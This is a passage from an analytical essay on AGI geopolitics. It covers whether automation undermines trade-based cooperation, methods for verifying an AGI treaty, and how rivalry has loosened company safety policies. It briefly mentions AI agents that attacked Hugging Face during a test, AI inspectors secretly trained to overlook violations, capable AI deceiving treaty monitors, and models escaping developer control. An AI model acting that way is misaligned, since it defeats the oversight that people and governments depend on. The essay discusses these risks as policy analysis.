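AI could replace trade that exists because labour is cheaper abroad. Suppose the cloth and machinery for a shirt cost $4 in any country. Labour adds $6 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and shipping adds $1. The rich country therefore imports shirts for $6 instead of making them for $10. If automation then removes nine-tenths of the labour cost in both countries, a domestic shirt costs $4.60 and an imported one $5.10, so the trade stops. Trade in copper would continue, because it depends on where the ore is. Trade in advanced chips might continue too, because a chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and few countries can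 afford one.

### Two complications in the paper

Gubrud expected only some states to become self-reliant. Countries that couldn't develop the technology themselves would lose the market for their labour and raw materials. They would depend more than ever on advanced countries for access to the technology, and those countries could demand political loyalty in return. He predicted a partial return to imperialism, with the major powers competing for client states.

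This could make it easier to regulate AGI in weaker states. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a precedent, since states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections were promised help with civil nuclear power. A country with AGI could share its benefits only with states that agreed not to build their own. But if the United States demanded inspections and China didn't, a weaker state could choose China. The great powers would have to agree on terms first, and Gubrud expected them to need each other least.

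His conclusion also complicates the argument, because he called for much more cooperation even though he expected states to lose a reason to cooperate. He thought the only way to avoid another world war was an "integrated international security system", which he described as effectively a single global regime. States would agree on common laws and let each other monitor their territory, but they would keep their own local laws rather than form a world government.

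He also thought they should start early, because it is easier to agree on controls in peacetime than to stop an arms race already under way. But the only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and they are fewest when relations are good. He wanted a treaty banning weapons in orbit, and rules for dividing the resources of the sea and space before anybody could exploit them.

Gubrud and Shulman therefore disagree less than their usual pairing suggests. Both think the technology creates a strong need for cooperation. Shulman points to one motive for cooperating that may grow, and Gubrud points to another that may shrink.

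### Treder's version

Mike Treder, co-founder of the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made a similar argument eight years later in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005). He attributed the absence of a third world war to nuclear deterrence and to interdependence, meaning that states would lose much if they stopped trading with each other. He expected nanotechnology to weaken both.

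Treder imagined portable factories that could produce their own weight in goods every day. A country that had them would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, and could stockpile weapons that its neighbours would find hard to count. Exporters would suffer. Treder's example was China, which then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he feared that economic turmoil there could lead to violence.

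Treder rejected a ban on the technology as impractical and wanted new mechanisms to replace the two he expected to fail. His essay explains the link between trade and peace more directly than Gubrud's paper does, but it offers no data on that link and relies on the same machines, which nobody has built.

### What trade is worth to an agreement

Like the threat of sabotage, the threat of losing a trading partner could penalise racing without any authority above the two states.

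Suppose two states have agreed not to rush to AGI. Trade between them is worth 10 a year to each. A state that breaks the agreement gains 30 once, but the other state then stops trading with it for good. Each state counts next year's benefits as worth 0.8 of this year's, the year after as 0.8 × 0.8, and so on. If T is the yearly value of trade and d is the discount, then:

value of future trade = T × d / (1 − d)

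With T = 10 and d = 0.8, the future trade is worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, which adds up to 40. A state that broke the agreement would gain 30 but lose 40, so the agreement holds. If automation halves the value of trade, the future trade is worth only 20 and the agreement fails. It fails whenever trade is worth less than 7.5 a year, so a fall of just over a quarter would be enough.

| Situation | Loss from breaking the agreement | Does it hold against a gain of 30? |
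|---|---|---|
| **Trade worth 10 a year** | 40 | Yes |
| **Automation halves trade** | 20 | No |
| **Trade worth 10, but next year counts for 0.7** | 23 | No |
| **Halved trade, plus an expected accident loss of 15** | 35 | Yes |

In the third row, an agreement could fail before trade falls at all, because a government that expects AGI to transform the economy within a few years has less reason to care about trade after the transformation.

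The last row combines Gubrud's argument with Shulman's. If racing also exposes a state to accidents, that danger gives it a reason to cooperate, which can offset the loss of trade. Whether cooperation gets harder or easier then depends on whether the value of trade or the perceived danger changes more.

The argument also depends on how much a state would gain by breaking the agreement. If breaking it brought lasting dominance worth 1,000, even the original level of trade could not protect the agreement. Gubrud's argument therefore matters most when being first brings a large but not decisive advantage.

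A threat to end trade must also be believable, because carrying it out hurts both sides. With trade worth 10 a year, a state might decide to forgive its partner. If the partner thinks punishment is 60 percent likely, it expects to lose 24 and breaks the agreement. Less trade makes the threat more believable, because the state making it has less to lose by carrying it out. But if trade has halved, the partner would lose only 20 even if punishment were certain, so it would still break the agreement.

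### Whether automation reduces trade

Nobody can observe how AGI affects trade, but economists have studied how industrial robots do. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) examined trade between 26 rich countries and 181 others in 16 sectors over about two decades. Simply comparing robot use with trade could mislead, because competition from imports may lead companies to buy robots. The economists therefore predicted how many robots each sector would use from the country's initial income, the share of the sector's jobs that robots could do, and the world's total stock of robots.

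Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that a 10 percent increase in robots per hour worked was associated with a 6.1 percent rise in a rich country's imports from poorer countries in the same sector, and an 11.8 percent rise in its exports to them. If imports and exports both started at 100, total trade would grow from 200 to about 218. The automated factories produced more, so they bought more from abroad, and imports of parts and components rose the most. The later journal version (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) reports the same pattern.

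This is the opposite of what Gubrud's first step suggests. But the rich countries' exports grew faster than their imports, so their net imports from poorer countries in these sectors fell.

The results for Mexico fit Gubrud's argument better. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compared 1,805 local labour markets there between 1990 and 2015. Employment grew more slowly in places that had specialised in exports that American companies could later produce with robots. Faber estimates that Mexico had about 270,000 fewer jobs because of American robots. Exports fell by a similar proportion.

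Two further checks by Faber make it more likely that American robots were the cause. The exposed places had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, before robots were common, and exports from the affected industries to countries other than the United States did not fall significantly. The national figure is less certain than the local comparisons, because it depends on the assumption that cheaper goods created few jobs elsewhere in Mexico.

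A second study of Mexico had similar findings. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) estimates that one more robot per thousand American workers lowers growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. The United States added about half a robot per thousand workers between 2004 and 2014. The study found no effect on total wage employment in Mexico.

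These findings are compatible, because automation can make one supplier lose its market while trade as a whole grows. Artuc and colleagues average over many countries, and Faber notes that in Artuc and colleagues' results for the United States alone, robots did not raise imports from developing countries. For an agreement between two rivals, the trade between them matters more than the world total.

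### The hearing aid

The 3D printer is the closest existing technology to Gubrud's local production, because it can make an object from a digital file anywhere. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019), in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, cite a forecast that 3D printers could eliminate up to 40 percent of world trade by 2040. To test this, they studied hearing aids, whose manufacturers switched almost entirely to 3D printing in less than 500 days in the mid-2000s.

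They compared trade in hearing aids with trade in similar high-tech goods before and after 2007. Over nearly a decade, trade in hearing aids grew 58 percent more than it would have without the change. The journal version, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022), used the different dates on which producers adopted the technology and estimated that exports rose by roughly 80 percent. They found no sign that production had moved closer to customers.

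3D printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, so more people bought them. The price of those imported into the United States fell by around 25 percent. Production remained concentrated because producers needed scanners, software and technicians skilled at fitting the electronics into the shell, as well as printers.

Hearing aids are also light, which makes them cheap to ship. Freund and colleagues found that trade also usually grew for 35 other goods that manufacturers had begun to print, but the effect was smaller for heavier products and might even reverse for the bulkiest. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* adds that the gain could be short-lived if printers become easier for local producers or consumers to use.

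This is good evidence that machines able to make things anywhere won't automatically end trade in those things, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Hearing aids still came from a few countries partly because skilled people worked there, and AGI could supply much of that skill to any country with enough computers. It would do much less to replace scarce minerals or very expensive factories.

### Whether trade keeps the peace

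Gubrud's second step assumes that trade gives states a reason to avoid conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, Oneal and Russett (1997) found that pairs of states that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. The link remained after the researchers accounted for democracy, alliances and several other differences.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Pairs of states with close economic ties were more likely to have military disputes, though the ties made little difference to whether they went to war.

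The two studies covered different periods and measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with a partner by its national income, whereas Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Suppose two countries each have an income of 1,000. The first has total trade of 100, including 30 with its rival, which is 30 percent of its trade but only 3 percent of its income. The second has total trade of 600, including 90 with its rival, which is 15 percent of its trade but 9 percent of its income. The first country is more dependent by Barbieri's measure, and the second by Oneal and Russett's.

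Gubrud's argument is about what a state would lose if trade stopped, so Oneal and Russett's measure suits it better. But neither study can easily separate cause from effect. Governments and companies may avoid trading with countries they expect to fight, which would make trade seem to prevent more conflict than it does. Neighbours trade a lot and also have borders to fight over, which would bias the results the other way.

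The political scientist Dale Copeland offered a way to reconcile such results in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996). He argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends on a rival and expects to be cut off may fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil in the summer of 1941. The Japanese navy had perhaps two years' supply left, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

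In the worked example, suppose a state expects trade to end after one more year whatever it does. Its future trade is then worth 8 instead of 40, and the agreement fails even though trade has not yet fallen. A government that threatens to cut trade to win concessions may therefore lose the restraint that trade placed on the other state.

Copeland's argument also gives a reason to welcome self-reliance. A state that doesn't need foreign oil has no reason to seize it or to fear a blockade. If AGI made both sides fully self-reliant, one old cause of war would disappear. But Gubrud expected new disputes over the sea and space to replace it, and the two sides might not become self-reliant at the same time.

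### The war of 1914

People who doubt that trade prevents war usually cite the First World War. In 1913 Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. The writer Norman Angell had argued a few years earlier that a war between modern economies would ruin the victors as well as the defeated. He was largely right about the cost, but the two countries still went to war in 1914.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, reply that the First World War began in the Balkans between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, with Russia soon joining in. These states were less closely tied economically than those of western Europe, which had settled several earlier crises. Austria-Hungary had also closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia had found other buyers, so the two countries had less trade to lose when the crisis came.

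The Serbian case fits Gubrud's second step, although Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbian nationalism probably mattered much more than the livestock trade. The war also spread to Britain and Germany despite their trade with each other, mainly through alliances and Germany's invasion of Belgium. Trade seems to make a quarrel less likely to start, but it offers little protection once leaders think their survival is at stake. If leaders think losing a race to AGI would be fatal, trade will probably not restrain them either.

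### Workers and soldiers who refuse

Gubrud's point about workers and soldiers doesn't depend on trade. In October 1918 German admirals ordered their fleet to sea for a last battle with the British. Robot ships would have sailed, but the sailors refused. The mutiny spread, and within two weeks the Kaiser had abdicated and Germany had signed an armistice.

Cost also restrains arms races. Gubrud thought expense was the main reason other countries complained about American military superiority in the 1990s instead of competing with it. If automated factories could build weapons cheaply, a government would no longer have to choose between an arms race and its citizens' standard of living.

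*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that states have served their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things instead, governments lose that reason to serve their citizens, even if no AI ever disobeys its owner. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, because a country that waits for people to make decisions may fall behind one that lets AI make them.

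Critics reply that people could keep their influence through laws, property and votes, and could use their own AI systems to watch their governments. Retired people, for example, no longer work but have kept their savings and votes. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar hope, based on the economist Robin Hanson's views, that humanity as a whole could "retire" on its accumulated wealth. But they also compare people to Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had made their work almost worthless.

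Unlike horses, people made the laws, but the comparison with pensioners is too optimistic because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and want the same protection. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can pay their bills without taxing people much. Many are dictatorships. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that established democratic institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens less, and that people who don't yet have them would find it harder to win them.

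It is also unclear how much the public restrains arms races. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, public alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. But in 1909 British crowds demanded eight new battleships with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait," and Kennedy won votes by warning of a missile gap. Removing the public's influence would therefore remove pressure for restraint in some cases and pressure to build more weapons in others. The clearest loss would be refusals like the sailors', which can stop a war that a government has decided to continue.

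### Chips, minerals and export controls

The AI industry itself is far from self-reliant. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and much of the chips' memory comes from South Korea. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

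Each side has used these dependencies against the other. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign car plants soon had to stop work for lack of magnets. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, and Trump responded by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff.

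Trump and Xi then met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a recent extension of its own export restrictions. As in the worked example, both governments stood to lose a lot and reached a truce, in this case within about three weeks.

But the dispute also gave both countries a reason to escape the dependence that had produced the truce. The American defence department had already bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare earth mine, and promised it a minimum price. China had been funding its own chip industry for years, and in 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for chips, worth about $47 billion. When Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weakened chip, to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

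Export controls may also raise the danger of war over Taiwan. A war would probably destroy or disable TSMC's factories, which gives every country that relies on them a reason to keep the peace. Export controls limit what China can buy from those factories, so China would lose less if they stopped working. The controls may still be worth having if they slow down a dangerous rival, but their supporters should take this risk into account.

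### Automation or rivalry

Gubrud argues that automation makes states self-reliant, which makes them more hostile. In 2025 and 2026, the order was mostly reversed, with governments that were already hostile trying to become self-reliant.

Governments have had to pay companies to move production home or forbid them to buy abroad. If automation were the cause, companies would move production home because it had become cheaper, as in the example of the shirt. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in subsidies for factories because chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan. A Chinese company that obeys its government and avoids Nvidia's chips usually gets worse chips.

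Trade figures also suggest that automation has not made the United States self-reliant. According to the US Census Bureau, China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2024. If robots had replaced Chinese workers, total imports should have fallen too, but they grew from about $2.3 trillion to $3.3 trillion. American companies bought more from Mexico and Vietnam instead. The change began after the 2018 tariffs, and automation did not suddenly advance at that time. Some of the goods from Mexico and Vietnam contain Chinese parts, so the United States still depends on China more than the figures suggest.

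So far AI has made countries more dependent on each other in some ways, because every large developer wants more chips from the same few factories. The AI industry itself therefore provides little evidence for Gubrud's first step, that automation makes states self-reliant. His second step, that self-reliance makes cooperation harder, has more support. As the United States and China learn to manage without each other, whatever the reason, each has less to lose from a broken agreement.

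Automation could still speed up the move to self-reliance. The value of trade to a state is what the state would lose without it. Subsidised factories reduce that loss slowly and at great expense. AGI might reduce it quickly by supplying the engineers a new chip industry lacks, and a government that already distrusted its rival would be eager to use AGI this way. But the factories would still take years to build, and until then each side could seriously hurt the other by cutting off supplies.

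This supports Gubrud's advice to agree on controls early. In late 2025 the American and Chinese governments still needed each other enough to retreat from a trade war within weeks. But the United States tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. If Chinese leaders conclude that they will lose access to American chips whatever they agree to, the promise of continued trade will give them little reason to keep an agreement on AGI, even while the two countries still trade heavily.

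## Whether rivals could check that an AGI agreement is kept

Even a government that wants an AGI agreement will hesitate to sign one if its rival could secretly break it, so each side needs a way to verify that the other is complying. Early writers thought this would be very hard because an AGI project is easier to hide than a nuclear one. Shulman and Armstrong expected verification to require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every participating country. James Miller and the law professor John McGinnis also worried about secret projects.

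Sotala and Yampolskiy, who cite both men, were less sure. They noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which other states might notice. AI's development so far supports their view.

### What large data centres have changed

Companies now train their best models on many thousands of specialised chips running for months. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. The chips come from very few factories. A government that wants to know whether its rival is training a frontier model can therefore look for buildings, power lines and chips, as well as scientists.

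But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit stronger models every year unless the parties kept lowering it.

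A cheat could also spread training over many small sites, but this is still difficult. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest such training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it still used specialised AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. No government could commandeer that many in secret.

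A state that steals an AGI does not have to train one, so satellite images of its territory would show nothing unusual. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state might spend years on such a theft, with hackers attacking a laboratory's network while spies recruit its staff and others tamper with its equipment.

The size of a data centre also doesn't show how capable its models are. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which leaves no new training run for inspectors to find.

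### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a general explanation in 2023 of why some technologies are harder to control than others. They test each technology in two ways:

- **Distinguishability:** how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.
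- **Integration:** how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn how the country makes many other things.

Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they discover more secrets while looking when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe applied both tests to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Several of these technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

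| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | 16 cases, including warships: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreements possible, usually with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyberweapons: almost no agreements |

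The only agreement in the bottom right corner was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

Missiles show how the tests work. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the armed forces, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and no longer resembled space rockets. The two governments then agreed on limits that each could check with its own satellites.

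Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, largely because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. These two histories are the best evidence in the study, because in each the prospects for agreement changed as the technology did. But relations between the superpowers were also changing, and five cases are too few to show that agreement is impossible under the worst conditions.

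Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements on AI would be hard to check, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and because armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states agree on how to behave rather than on what they may build. Trump and Xi reportedly reached an understanding of this kind on human involvement in major military operations. But other states can respond only after someone has broken such a rule, which might be too late with AGI.

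*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large-scale computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. A big cluster of chips is a visible industrial plant, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. A limit on large training runs therefore makes AI more distinguishable but does little about its integration. If Daley is right, finding the data centres may be easier than persuading a government to let anyone look inside them.

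### Satellites and power records

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how sites become harder to identify this way as they get smaller.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | Good, if nobody is hiding it |
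| **1,000** | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| **100** | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to recognise smaller ones.

Electricity records can support satellite images and help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Getting the records also requires the power companies' cooperation, whereas a state can use its own satellites without permission.

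Both methods expose few secrets, but they don't reveal what the chips are doing. They are also much less reliable when a state deliberately hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, perhaps even 100,000, for instance by generating its own power and building underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that no single method would rule out hidden underwater sites, but several together would make such sites much harder to hide.

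### Chip registers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. A missing chip would be a sign of a possible violation, even if inspectors didn't know where it had gone.

This should work well for new chips, because a secret factory for advanced ones is not feasible at present. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million. That is about 5% of the total, but enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each.

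A chip could also report its own location, using a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

A register shows each side how much computing power the other has and where it is. A government that feared sabotage or missile strikes would be reluctant to hand over what amounts to a list of targets.

### Inspections of data centres

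Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, examine the cables between them and install tamper-proof cameras, and may not need to understand the work in progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections and let the site keep serving customers. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut off, which is simple to check.

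A new training method that tolerated slow connections would defeat the first of these measures. Inspectors can also check only the sites they know about, so most proposals include a right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice.

These visits would reveal much more than a satellite photograph. Daley warns that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can put its computing power to use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Governments would probably want to exempt sites that do secret military work, and a government that meant to cheat would put its AGI project in one of them.

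### Checks on what the chips computed

If data centres stay open for ordinary work, inspectors need some way to tell that work from forbidden training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several. One approach works roughly like this:

1. The developer logs every job and saves copies of its model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot change the copies later.
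2. The inspectors pick some of these intervals at random.
3. A small computer cluster that both sides have examined starts from one saved copy, repeats the logged work and checks that it arrives at the next copy.
4. Power meters estimate how much work the whole data centre did, and the inspectors compare this with the total in the log.

Inspectors can find false entries by repeating the work, and can use the meters to detect work that the developer left out. If 5 percent of the entries were false and the inspectors repeated 50 chosen at random, they would have a 92 percent chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.95^50).

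The calculation assumes that a false entry always fails the test. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a developer might write harmless-looking code that still produces the expected result.

Devices on the cables could instead record the data that passes between chips, or security features within the chips could log what the chips do. The chips' logs might eventually be the most complete record. But either China would have to trust features designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

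All these checks could expose the models, code and data that companies guard most carefully. Baker and colleagues therefore want machines to do the analysis in a sealed cluster and release only the result. They think states could eventually rely on such checks, but much of the equipment does not exist yet and nobody has tested it against a determined government.

### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology and have been useful elsewhere. These methods could reveal a hidden data centre or a false log. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting employees who speak up, and says that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

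A large secret project is much more likely than a small one to have a worker who reports it. Suppose each worker has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 92 percent with 500 workers and about 10 percent with 20. If AI takes over most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so relying on workers to report it will become less effective at the time when detection matters most.

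Workers' decisions are not really independent, either, because a government can choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than fifteen years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale.

Whistleblowers may also reveal far more than a violation, so a state is unlikely to accept a programme that encourages its scientists to talk to foreigners unless strict rules limit what those scientists may say and to whom.

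### How much doubt a government will accept

No combination of these methods would give certainty, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number was derived from the science. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

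Daley expects similar arguments about AI, and he thinks they could escalate. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. Its rival then has more doubt about whether it is cheating and demands more access, which worsens the fear of spying. Better AI might not help, because it could extract military secrets from the same records it uses to detect violations, including records collected years earlier. Opponents of an agreement could also present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

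Joint tests before the negotiations could limit these arguments. During the Cold War, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and diplomats later used their work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is advancing too fast for a programme that long. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures, which would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on a limit.

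### Breakout time

Verification also has to be fast. Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to cheat and its success. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. For an AGI agreement to protect the other side:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Daley wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, so that a rival can respond before a secret project builds AGI. If the project needs two months and the rival needs two weeks to respond, discovering it after one month leaves two weeks to spare, but discovering it after three months is too late.

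Breakout time can shrink even while everyone keeps the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause, with the follower six months behind. At first the follower would need twelve months of secret work, rather than six, to catch up with the paused leader, because it normally makes much of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that took ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

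Gan also works out how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If p is the chance of detection in time, and detection leads to an open race, a country has no reason to cheat when:

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

Verification doesn't have to be nearly perfect to remove the temptation to cheat, because a chance of detection of at least 32 percent is enough. But at 32 percent, a government that cheated anyway, because it was reckless or weighed the outcomes differently, would succeed 68 percent of the time.

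As breakout time shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to keep p at 32 percent. In the example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, still short of the five-year pause that Plan A calls for. Closely matched rivals would have even less time, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could break out in 4.4 months at the start instead of twelve.

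These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that merely overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, although in his model a leader that waited three years and then restarted would still reach the most advanced AI first. Whatever the dates, an agreement that stops training but lets the number of chips grow becomes easier to break every month.

A limit on new chips would slow this decline, and destroying chips would lengthen breakout time further, but neither would stop the decline entirely if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. According to the draft treaty, shutting off all AI chips is not clearly worth the loss of their ordinary uses, because inspectors should be able to follow the chips and check what they do.

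### AI systems as inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed AI inspectors that report only violations, an idea that Shulman had suggested long before, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. Such inspectors could ease the conflict between checking and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because a laboratory could give them unlimited access without endangering its secrets.

Two states might agree on a program to check compliance and install it on a sealed machine inside each laboratory. The program would read every log and message, and once a month it would turn on a green light if the laboratory was complying or a red light if it was not. The laboratory could erase the machine so that it wouldn't retain secrets, as a human inspector would. Even a program designed to leak secrets could send out only twelve yes-or-no answers a year, or twelve bits, while a model takes up trillions of bits.

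The states would still have to trust the program to turn on the red light. Its builder might have trained it to ignore some violations, and researchers have no reliable way to find such a flaw in a large model. Each state could bring its own inspector and let either one raise the alarm, but this would produce more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly turned on the red light in 1 percent of monthly checks, two inspectors at each of 50 sites would raise at least one false alarm in 63 percent of months. People would have to investigate, and they would see the secrets the program was supposed to protect.

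An AI inspector might also fail without being sabotaged. Lawfare, discussing AI in intelligence agencies, warns that an agency must check both that a system is accurate and that it is doing the job the agency thinks it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test. Governments would need much better evidence that a similar system was reliable before letting it judge whether a nuclear rival had broken a treaty.

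The inspected state also controls the building and could feed the program false records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that withstand highly capable AI working for the other side. An AI inspector would probably have to be about as capable as the AI trying to fool it, but an agreement to pause would limit the inspectors too. The permitted systems might match a cheating state's early in a pause, but might fall behind after months of secret progress.

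## What competition has done to AI rules so far

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AGI that inspectors could check. But companies and governments have spent several years writing their own rules, and they have often named a competitor as the reason for weakening them. This may sometimes be an excuse, because blaming a rival sounds better than admitting that a rule was expensive.

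### Company promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the safeguards each one requires. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

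OpenAI's only stated reason here is a rival. That reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, they lose little when OpenAI's model refuses. The reasoning does not hold for accidents, because a second model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger from the first. The condition about overall risk ought to cover this case, but OpenAI itself decides whether it is met. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment so far.

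Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

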